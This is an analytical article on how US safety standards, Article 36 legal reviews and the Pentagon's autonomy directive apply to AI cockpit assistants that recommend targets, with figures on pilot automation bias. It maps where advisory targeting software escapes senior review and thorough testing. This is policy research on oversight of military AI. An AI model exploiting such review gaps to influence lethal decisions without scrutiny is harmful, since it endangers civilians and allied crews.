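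If a faulty altimeter reads 300 metres too high and the pilot descends into a hill, people would call the crash an accident. The pilot descended deliberately, but acted on false information from the equipment. A pilot who fires at the wrong target because of a false label is in much the same position.

The standard's stated purpose also supports this reading. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E, formally titled *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), gives the aim as managing risks through engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations". Leaving wrong identifications to tactics and training treats them as operational considerations.

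There is a reasonable case for excluding deliberate shots at the wrong target. The same foreword describes the goal as protecting people from "accidental death", and weapons exist to cause intentional deaths. To separate the wanted deaths from the unwanted ones, safety engineers would need to understand rules of engagement, enemy tactics and the mix of aircraft in the sky, and few munitions specialists do. Excluding all deliberate shots is an easy rule to apply, and it keeps the boards working on fuzes and rocket motors, which they understand very well.

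A safety engineer could therefore reasonably read the definition as covering the friendly crew's death and list it as a mishap. The text could also support a programme manager who wanted to leave the death out, which would be less work.

### Civilians get a mention

The Pentagon amended the standard on 27 September 2023 to take account of civilian harm. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. The new definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths and injuries resulting from military operations, and does not require the event to be unintentional. Programmes must also identify any civilian harm requirements that apply to their system and write them into its specification.

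This gives a safety engineer a better basis for asking about airliners. A programme could, for example, specify how often its assistant may mislabel an airliner as hostile. But the amendment doesn't set such a limit, and the action item behind it gave only the examples of making a weapon safe, aborting it after launch and adjusting its explosive yield. These reduce the harm a weapon can do, whereas a correct label could keep the pilot from firing. The Pentagon's civilian harm plan dealt with target misidentification under a separate objective.

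The amendment is also oddly selective, because its new definition covers the passengers if the contact with the failed transponder is an airliner, but not the crew if it is an allied fighter. For the fighter crew, the engineer must again argue about what "unintentional" means.

The Pentagon has been slow to replace the standard. A working group first looked for a civilian replacement and found only one of 31 candidates worth a full evaluation. It rejected that one partly because it didn't require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. By 2024 the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, and there were plans to publish a revision F in increments if the Pentagon approved, according to an NDIA briefing. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended revision E as the current version.

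### Less control, less checking

If a programme accepts that killing the friendly crew would be a mishap, the standard determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the assistant's software.

Engineers assess hardware risk by combining the severity of a mishap with its probability, which they can estimate by testing 1,000 switches, for example, and counting the failures. The standard's drafters thought software reliability could not be estimated this way, according to a passage quoted by the software-testing company LDRA, so they replaced probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

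Smith reproduces the five control categories. Category 1 software acts on dangerous hardware with no possibility of a planned intervention. Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. This category also includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately to prevent a mishap, such as a warning to abort a missile already in flight. Category 3 software issues commands that a person has to complete, or informs critical decisions, and there are independent backups. Category 4 software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on the information to avoid a mishap. Category 5 software has no role in safety.

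The assistant in the example doesn't properly fit either category 3 or category 4, so the choice between them is open to argument. Category 4 seems natural because the friendly crew lives if the pilot ignores the recommendation and does nothing. But its wording refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for mishaps with marginal or negligible consequences. Information that could get a crew killed is safety-critical, which points to category 3. That category requires redundant, independent protection, which a fighter lacks if it has no other means of identifying the contact.

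The choice matters because the category and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of checking. For a catastrophic outcome, the standard's values are:

| Control category | Index | What engineers must analyse | Risk level if they don't finish the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: acts alone | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| 2: acts, with time for a safeguard | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
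| 3: informs or commands, with independent backups | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
| 4: only informs | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium |
| 5: no safety role | 5 | Nothing | None |

The first four rows also require in-depth safety testing. A friendly crew dies in all four cases, but software that only provides information requires just two of the four kinds of analysis.

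In the example, the missing design analysis could be the important one, because that is where engineers would examine how the software weighs evidence. A requirements review would check that the requirements forbid the assistant from calling a contact hostile after a valid friendly reply. An architecture review would check that the reply reaches the assistant. Neither would necessarily reveal that the assistant treats the lack of a reply as strong evidence of an enemy. Testing might still expose this fault if it included a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

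The last column affects who can accept the risk when a programme doesn't complete the analysis. For category 1 software, the programme must record a high risk, which only the service's top acquisition official can accept. For category 4, the risk is medium, and the programme manager can accept it.

Moving the assistant up to category 1 wouldn't solve everything. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about its mistakes, because its behaviour depends on numbers it learned from data. The checking is also meant to show that the software performs as required, which depends on the programme setting a limit on wrong labels, as it does in an operational test.

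Because the index uses control in place of probability, it also doesn't reflect error rates that testers can measure. An assistant that mislabels 2% of friendly aircraft gets the same index as one that mislabels 20%. Engineers may use test results to reassess the risk later, but the error rate doesn't affect the initial decision about how thoroughly to examine the assistant.

### The person in between

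The lighter checking is defensible because a category 4 program can't kill anyone unless a person acts on its output. The pilot has training, a briefing, rules of engagement and perhaps a controller to ask, and can always hold fire. Pilots also use maps, radios and intelligence reports when deciding whether to shoot, and analysing every line of code behind them would be very expensive. It makes sense to put the most effort into checking software that could release a missile by itself.

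This defence assumes that the pilot is an independent check, just as the second lock on a fuze is independent of the first. Suppose that, among friendly aircraft with failed transponders, the assistant misidentifies 2% and a pilot working alone would misidentify 5%. If their errors were independent, the assistant and the pilot would both be wrong on 1 in 1,000 of these aircraft.

But the pilot and the assistant may be relying on the same radar track and missing reply, and the pilot has already seen the word "hostile" on the display. If pilots accepted 80% of the assistant's wrong labels, the two would be wrong together about 1.6% of the time, sixteen times as often. The 80% is only an illustration, and the software table doesn't require a figure for how often pilots actually catch such errors.

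A fuze designer who claimed that two locks were independent would have to show the board that no single fault could open both. Category 3 similarly requires independent backups, but category 4, which reduces checking more, does not. A programme could correct this without waiting for revision F by placing an assistant in category 4 only after showing that pilots have another source of identification and time to use it.

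The right category can also change while the software stays the same. Smith advises engineers to reassess older functions when they become part of a larger system. Suppose the Air Force connects the assistant to an uncrewed wingman that turns towards any contact labelled hostile and prepares a missile. The label, previously one piece of information on a pilot's display, would then trigger those actions.

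## Do legal reviews and autonomy rules reach a system that only recommends?

The law of war governs whom a force may attack, which gives lawyers, but not munitions specialists, a reason to examine a tactical assistant. Most states are bound by treaty to check that they can use a new weapon lawfully. The United States doesn't accept that duty but reviews its weapons anyway, and it has a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It is unclear whether the weapons reviews or the directive cover software that only gives advice.

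### Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state can't field it if every use would be unlawful, and the reviewers set conditions if only some uses would be.

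More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but few seem to conduct legal reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so. The true number may be higher, since states tend to keep their reviews secret. Among states outside the protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

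Buchan thinks that even states not bound by Article 36 have a narrower duty to check their weapons. The Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and a state can hardly do that if it fields weapons without checking them. This duty would begin only shortly before fielding, whereas Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon.

The treaty doesn't specify who does the review. A standing committee, a single defence ministry official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could do it, though Buchan doubts that a commander could manage it for complex AI. Reviewers don't have to be engineers, but they need to understand the test results well enough to draw legal conclusions from them.

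A country that buys a weapon has to do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. Britain reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. An ally that bought an American fighter with a tactical assistant would therefore have to do its own review of the assistant, provided its lawyers thought Article 36 covered it.

### Weapon, means or method?

Lawyers generally define a weapon as something that can carry out an attack, meaning an act of violence against the adversary. A label on a display doesn't meet that definition. But many states also review weapon systems, which include any component that forms an "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have argued that a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of a missile system should be reviewed with that system.

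Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because it runs without a break from identifying an incoming rocket to intercepting it. In a fighter, the pilot interrupts that sequence by deciding whether to follow the assistant's advice. A lawyer could still argue that the assistant is part of the weapon system because it uses the fighter's own sensors and picks the missile, and because a pilot would seldom fire at long range without the assistant's advice.

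This argument matters most in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which covers the warhead but not the assistant.

For parties to the protocol, a system that only recommends is easier to bring under legal review as a "means of warfare." One common definition of the term covers equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Buchan applies this to three Israeli programs used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although human analysts vet the results and officers make the final decisions, Buchan considers all three means of warfare because they help the analysts and officers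 find targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not qualify.

If Buchan is right about Lavender, a cockpit assistant is almost certainly a means of warfare too. Lavender's output passes through analysts and senior officers before anyone plans a strike, while a pilot may act on the assistant's label within seconds.

The weak point is the word "direct", because a person still decides whether to fire the missile after the assistant applies the label. If an effect that passes through a person's decision counts as direct, weather forecasts and tanker schedules might need review too. The best answer is probably that a forecast affects whether a force can attack, while the assistant affects whom it attacks, which is what matters under the law of war. But the treaty's drafters didn't define the term, and a government that preferred to skip the review could defend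 the narrower reading.

Klaudia Klonowska's 2020 article on decision support systems, as Buchan summarises it, avoids this problem. It implies that such systems can be means of warfare, but concludes that they are at least *methods* of warfare and so need review either way. A method is a way of using a weapon or other equipment, such as bombing from high altitude. Firing beyond visual range based on a software identification could well be one.

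However, lawyers use "method" to mean the general way a force fights, not its particular tactics and procedures. An air force that wrote the practice into its doctrine would be adopting a method. If one squadron started trusting the labels because they had been right all month, that would look more like a procedure, which would not require a review.

Now suppose the same software runs on a ground terminal, where a controller reads the recommendation and radios it to the pilot. The friendly crew with the failed transponder is in the same danger, but the legal position is a little different:

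| Test | Assistant in the fighter | Same software on a ground terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | No | No |
| Integral part of a weapon system | Arguable, because it uses the aircraft's sensors and picks the missile | Probably not, unless it feeds target data straight to the weapon |
| Means of warfare | Yes, on Buchan's reasoning | Yes, because it still informs targeting |
| Method of warfare | Yes, if firing on its advice is established practice | Yes, on the same condition |

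Only the second row changes, but it is the one the United States uses. Moving the software to the ground therefore makes a US legal review less likely, although the software's mistakes would be no less serious, since a controller at one terminal might direct a dozen fighters. Denmark's military manual extends reviews to "delivery systems", which would cover the fighter but not clearly the terminal.

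### Lawful advice can be bad advice

A legal reviewer first looks for a rule that specifically prohibits or restricts the system, then considers the general rules of international law. The reviewer has to decide whether the state can lawfully use the system in the normal or expected way. The review does not cover efficiency, ethics or value for money.

Much of what makes tactical advice bad therefore falls outside a legal review. For example, an assistant might tell the pilot to hold course for 20 seconds too long, which brings the fighter within range of an enemy missile. But the law of war doesn't forbid a force to lose its own aircraft through poor tactics, or to waste missiles by firing them from too far away.

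The quality of an assistant's advice becomes a legal matter when the assistant misidentifies civilians. The principle of distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at military objectives, and the principle of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to minimise harm to civilians. Pilots who relied on an assistant that routinely labelled airliners hostile would have trouble complying with either.

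Even then, one wrong label isn't automatically a breach. Buchan contrasts two soldiers who fire into a wood. The first hears a rustle and shoots blindly, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. The second is crossing enemy territory, has intelligence reports of an attack planned from that wood, and shoots at movement there, which probably isn't. Similarly, a pilot who fires on a "hostile" label alone is in a weaker legal position than one who also asked a command aircraft and checked the civil air routes. If the contact is an airliner, the passengers die and the error counts against the assistant in both cases, but the law may condemn only the first pilot.

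These rules protect the friendly crew less, because distinction and precautions apply to civilians, not to an allied fighter crew. An air force that shoots down an ally by mistake hasn't clearly broken either principle. Reviewers should consider all the international law that binds their state, including human rights law, so they may find another basis for asking about friendly fire. But a reviewer who applied only the usual tests could approve an assistant with an excellent record on airliners and a very poor one on allied fighters.

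A review may be most useful for the limits it sets on a system's use. Buchan describes an armed vehicle that can tell combatants from civilians while moving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist for keeping the vehicle within the conditions where it works.

A condition like that could make a tactical assistant much safer. Suppose the assistant mislabels as "hostile" 0.1% of airliners inside their normal corridors and 10% of those that storms have pushed outside. If 500 of every 10,000 airliners are outside, it will mislabel about 60, including 50 outside the corridors. The reviewer could forbid pilots to rely on a "hostile" label outside the corridors unless a second source confirmed it. If the second source were reliable, this condition would keep pilots from relying on more than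 80% of the false "hostile" labels, although it would apply to only 5% of the airliners.

The reviewer can write this condition only if testers have measured the two error rates separately. Article 36 also sets no maximum acceptable error rate, so a reviewer who learns that the assistant mislabels 0.6% of airliners overall still has to decide whether that is compatible with the principle of distinction.

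Good test results may not be enough. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a neural network distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Its training data may be synthetic or incomplete, and an enemy may learn to fool it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to impose strict limits or refuse approval.

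Few neural networks would fully meet that standard. Reviewers would then have to either restrict the system heavily or accept a good test record in place of an explanation. Since states classify most reviews, outsiders can't easily find out which option reviewers choose.

More may soon depend on that choice in the United States. The Pentagon has moved to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A supplier that doubted its model could tell a bomber from an airliner would find it harder to prohibit its use for that task by contract, so legal limits would matter more.

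### When retraining makes a system new

Article 36 applies only to what is "new", and a tactical assistant may change every week. Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a material change. For example, a program that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone doesn't need one just because it has become lighter.

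Governments and institutions differ on when a system should be reviewed again. A guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross refers to modifications that alter a weapon's function. Britain's policy is to review a system again after any change in its "use or capability". Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than the treaty requires.

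The wording of the test could determine whether an update needs a legal review. In Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch, engineers taught an F-35's model to recognise new radar emitters between flights. Identifying one more radar is arguably a new capability, so the British test might require a review each time. Under Buchan's test, the update probably wouldn't be a material change, because the model is still doing the same job.

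An update that changes only the error rates is a harder case. Suppose retraining helps the assistant recognise a new enemy fighter but also raises the share of airliners it calls hostile from 0.5% to 2%. A test based on function would miss this change because the assistant still does the same job, yet it would endanger civilians by misidentifying airliners four times as often. The change should surely count as material, since the reviews exist to prevent unlawful attacks. Buchan leaves such questions to case-by-case judgement, which requires someone to notice the change first.

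Lawyers can't realistically do a full review after every update if updates take minutes. Even the memo Defense Secretary Hegseth signed in September 2026 to field counter-drone equipment faster allowed 10 days for a weapon's legal review once reviewers had the information they needed, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

A reviewer could approve a range of updates in advance. For example, an update might need no new review as long as the assistant misidentifies fewer than 1 in 200 test airliners as hostile and pilots still use it for the same purpose. A computer could check the first condition before each flight. But that check is only useful if the test airliners resemble real ones, so someone would still have to revisit the test data when the assistant is used in a new region.

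The counter-drone memo exempts systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The guidance doesn't apply to fighters, but if the Pentagon took the same approach to them, a program that identified a target could get a much lighter check than the missile because it wasn't classified as a weapon.

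### The Pentagon's autonomy directive

The United States has another set of rules that fits a cockpit assistant better, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny, along with design and testing duties that apply more widely. It doesn't prohibit any type of system, as an article in Lawfare points out, although many people think it bans certain kinds of weapon.

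The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. This second category includes weapon systems whose software, much like a tactical assistant, handles "cuing potential targets to operators; prioritizing selected targets; timing of when to fire", as long as the operator keeps control over selecting the target.

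The directive clearly covers crewed fighters, because its scope includes armed platforms "operated by onboard personnel". It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it would not cover the same software on an unarmed command aircraft. It probably would not cover the ground terminal either, unless the Pentagon treated the terminal as part of the fighter's weapon system.

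The directive also largely settles whether a cockpit assistant needs a US legal review. It requires the military services to ensure legal reviews whenever they intend to acquire or modify a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the fighter with its assistant is such a system, lawyers must review it, however they interpret "means of warfare." The requirement isn't limited to material modifications, so one could argue that it covers retraining.

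The directive also describes what went wrong in the running example better than the law of war or the safety standards that weapon boards use. Its stated aim is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning any use of force on a person or object that the commander or operator hadn't meant to target. No commander meant to target an allied fighter. The definition covers more than civilians, and it applies whether or not the pilot meant to press the button.

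Its definition of failure is similarly broad. Besides malfunctions and coding errors, it lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder could count as an unanticipated situation even if the assistant's code ran as intended.

### What the directive requires

The services must test semi-autonomous weapon systems in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. This duty applies however a service buys the system, and whether or not the Pentagon's operational test office oversees it. So on paper, a service can't avoid testing a tactical assistant by putting it on a fast acquisition pathway.

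The system's interface must also be readily understandable to trained operators, and its technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can and can't do.

The duties are less clear once a system is in service. After initial operational testing, further changes need testing to make sure they haven't degraded "critical safety features", a term the directive doesn't define. If a programme counts only the interlocks that stop a missile from launching accidentally, a retrained assistant could pass with worse labels than before. A separate clause gives better protection by requiring the services to watch for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more testing, so that there is enough confidence the system will "continue to avoid unintended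 engagements".

The directive gives no figure for how many unintended engagements are too many. It calls for reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. That is sensible, because an assistant that avoided wrong recommendations by never recommending a shot would be useless in a war. But the directive doesn't say how to weigh a wrong shot against a missed one, and the acceptable level depends on that. It also sets no "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", though establishing them is among the research priorities overseen by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

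Some evidence suggests that practice lags behind the Pentagon's AI policies. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, whose uses included identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo, which is less binding than a directive. Even so, the three officials who didn't know about monitoring probably hadn't budgeted for it.

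### Which systems escape senior review

Autonomous weapons generally need approval before formal development and again before fielding. Each approval involves the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Under Secretary for either research or acquisition. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that the testing is proportionate to the consequences of an unintended engagement, and, before fielding, that a monitoring regime is in place. Without their approval or a waiver, the programme can't proceed.

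Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from this review unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A tactical assistant has to be tested, but it goes through the ordinary acquisition process, so no senior official has to be satisfied that the service has met its testing duties. The other exemptions are for certain human-supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles, and for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

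Under the directive, the Pentagon's acquisition chief must ensure that acquisition guidance requires a written determination when a system qualifies for an exemption. A working group can advise on whether a system needs senior review, but only if a service or agency asks. In an urgent case, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. A legislative provision archived in AGORA as *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notification of such waivers a requirement under US law. It wouldn't affect a system that never needed a waiver because its developers had classed it as semi-autonomous.

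That classification depends on who selects the target, which the definitions make hard to determine. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but it also lets semi-autonomous software identify "potential" targets. On a display with twelve contacts, the assistant might mark one as hostile, rank it first, choose a missile and put up a prompt, and the pilot then presses the button. Formally the pilot has selected the target, but the software identified it as hostile and offered no other.

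This would probably still count as semi-autonomous, because the pilot could have declined. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a critic could argue that approving a prompt in two seconds isn't judgement. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the three senior officials don't have to decide what it means for a semi-autonomous system.

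The case for exempting advice, like the case for checking it lightly under the safety standard, is that it harms nobody unless a person acts on it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats this need for human action as the central difference in risk between decision support systems and autonomous weapons. Without an exemption, three senior officials would also have to give two approvals to every program that ranked targets. Their time is limited, so they would either become a bottleneck or stop reading the files.

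Their comparison also gives a reason to treat cockpit assistants more strictly than most decision support. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third. Decision support systems work across several phases, and many help staff who have hours or days to check a target list. A cockpit assistant works in the third phase, as an autonomous weapon does, and the pilot may have only seconds to check its advice. Blanchard and Bruun note that decision support systems and autonomous weapons can be hard to distinguish in practice, and that a human who relies too much on the software may end up passively approving its recommendations.

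The case for the exemption depends on how often pilots reject wrong recommendations. Suppose the same identification model is installed in two aircraft, firing by itself in the first and only advising the pilot in the second. The first would normally need two senior approvals, while the second would need none. If pilots accepted 80% of the model's wrong recommendations, the second aircraft would cause 80% as many wrong shots as the first. If they accepted only 5%, the difference in treatment would be easy to defend. The directive grants the exemption without requiring anyone to measure how often pilots accept wrong recommendations.

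### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. The update must promote AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

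The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". For a tactical assistant, somebody must still specify how often a "hostile" label has to be right. The order also doesn't tell the Pentagon to change how it treats semi-autonomous systems.

Press coverage up to early December 2026 seems to contain no report of a finished update, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline without saying so. In April it revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and the change became public only when Bloomberg reporters saw the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

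Most discussion of the update has been about fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of "autonomous weapon system". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a complete rewrite. For tactical assistants, it would matter more to change the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, for example by adding a rule on how much independent information a pilot must have before the choice of target counts as the pilot's own.

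The April doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a future assistant that fired unless the pilot stopped it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive, and would need senior review unless an exemption for defensive or non-lethal systems applied. Unless the update changes that boundary, the doctrine's plans would make some assistants subject to the stricter process.

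Other parts of the presidential memorandum may affect assistants sooner. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI to the White House, which would review them before any publication. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is meant to stop suppliers from disabling or altering software in a crisis, but it would also require a supplier to tell the government before retraining an assistant, which would give someone a chance to test the new version.

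International negotiators are also concentrating on autonomous weapons, which can select and kill a target without a human making the final decision. In November 2026 states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" rules for these weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter summary of press reports. Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support systems to the existing talks, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, though they accept that this will depend on political appetite. In Buchan's view, a binding treaty would oblige its parties to review their existing systems again. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the wording agreed in Geneva also allows an instrument without legal force, which would not by itself require those reviews.

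## Can the pilot be the final check?

Because a pilot decides whether to fire, the autonomy directive exempts a tactical assistant from senior review, and the system safety standard lets engineers check its software less thoroughly. This reasoning holds only if pilots usually catch bad advice, and experimenters can measure how often they do.

To catch a wrong "hostile" label, a pilot needs information that the assistant lacked or misread, enough time to look at it, the skill to see that the label doesn't fit, and the freedom to refuse. In the case of the friendly aircraft with the failed transponder, a pilot who can ask a command aircraft that has followed the contact since take-off has a good chance of saving the friendly crew. Even a skilled pilot has almost no chance of doing so with ten seconds to decide, no one on the radio and orders to engage anything the software scores above 90%.

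### Why half the errors may be optimistic

Suppose the assistant gets 2% of its recommendations wrong and pilots catch half of the errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong. Pilots stop 10 of them, and the other 10, or 1% of all recommendations, go through.

But some errors are much easier to catch than others. The assistant may misread good data, for example by calling an aircraft a bomber when its track shows it climbing out of a civil airport. A pilot who looks at the track will probably notice the mistake. With the failed transponder, the data themselves are misleading, so checking them again seems to confirm the wrong label.

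Suppose pilots catch 90% of misreadings but only 10% of errors that come from misleading data. If *c* is the share of errors that come from misleading data, then

catch rate = 0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c*

| Share of errors from misleading data | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 30% | 14 |
| 100% | 10% | 18 |

The pilots are equally good in every row, and the assistant is wrong equally often. Only the causes of its errors differ.

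Better software may therefore also help less than its error rate suggests. In the 50% row, 10 of the 20 errors are misreadings. If developers eliminate eight of those, the assistant's errors fall by 40%, from 20 to 12. But pilots were already catching most misreadings, so the errors they miss fall only from 10 to 9.2. With the original software, a second source that let pilots catch half of the misleading-data errors would cut missed errors to 6.

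### Students, airline cockpits and fighter crews

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the classic evidence is old. Skitka's *Automation* describes a laboratory study for NASA in which 80 students, not pilots, did a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on six others.

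The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of its six false instructions and missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without the aid missed only 0.18 of those events. The students with the aid thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain their errors.

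Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays for the same two kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that in older tests, nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, despite what their other indicators showed.

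Experts doing their own jobs may be more careful than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, and among the nine, the studies that did the same found much less bias than the others. A fighter pilot has much more reason to check a machine's answer than someone doing online tasks for small payments.

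The most relevant recent test of aircrew is a French study, *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026). It put 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit. While the crews flew a low-level route, a simulated drone proposed a target every 90 seconds. Each proposal came with a picture and a sentence about where the target lay relative to a landmark. Half the sentences were wrong, and the crew had ten seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

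At first the crews misjudged about half the proposals, no better than guessing. Eighteen of them then practised on 160 examples for 45 minutes, with feedback. A day later their error rate was 25%, compared with 43% for the others, and they answered about a second faster. So brief practice can improve this skill. But even the trained crews got a quarter of the answers wrong when everything they needed was on the display, and reading a spatial description is easier to practise than recognising a friend with no transponder. Both groups also reported a similar drop in workload, so asking them how hard the task felt would not have shown who had improved.

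A real assistant would be wrong much less than half the time, which may make its errors harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite in the cadet study below found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Rare errors are also harder to test. To measure a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, testers need about 96 wrong recommendations, and an assistant that errs 2% of the time would have to make about 4,800 recommendations to produce that many. Testers can save time by planting extra errors, but pilots who see errors often will probably become more suspicious than they would be on patrol.

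In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 novices flew an F-16 simulator accompanied by four drones. The drones' combined sensor data produced a confidence score for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening each drone's own readings.

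They still identified targets less accurately when the advice was bad throughout a mission or at its start. Their trust also depended heavily on first impressions. When the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, trust did not fall significantly. On a real patrol, an assistant could easily get a few ordinary contacts right and then an unusual one wrong. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct, but combat pilots often don't. The training company CAE funded the study, whose main accuracy results combine the pilots with the novices.

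In a US Air Force study, experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones, and an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Designers may be able to help busy pilots decide when to check the autonomy. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guided pilots' attention while simulated autonomy appeared to fly the aircraft through combat manoeuvres. Pilots did better on their other tasks, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more, though the extra trust is a benefit only if the autonomy is reliable.

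### Friend or enemy at West Point

The experiment closest to a hostile-or-friendly decision tested army cadets rather than aircrew. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge from the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

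When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, after adjustment for background and skill. Civilians did so 18.2% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they did not test the cause.

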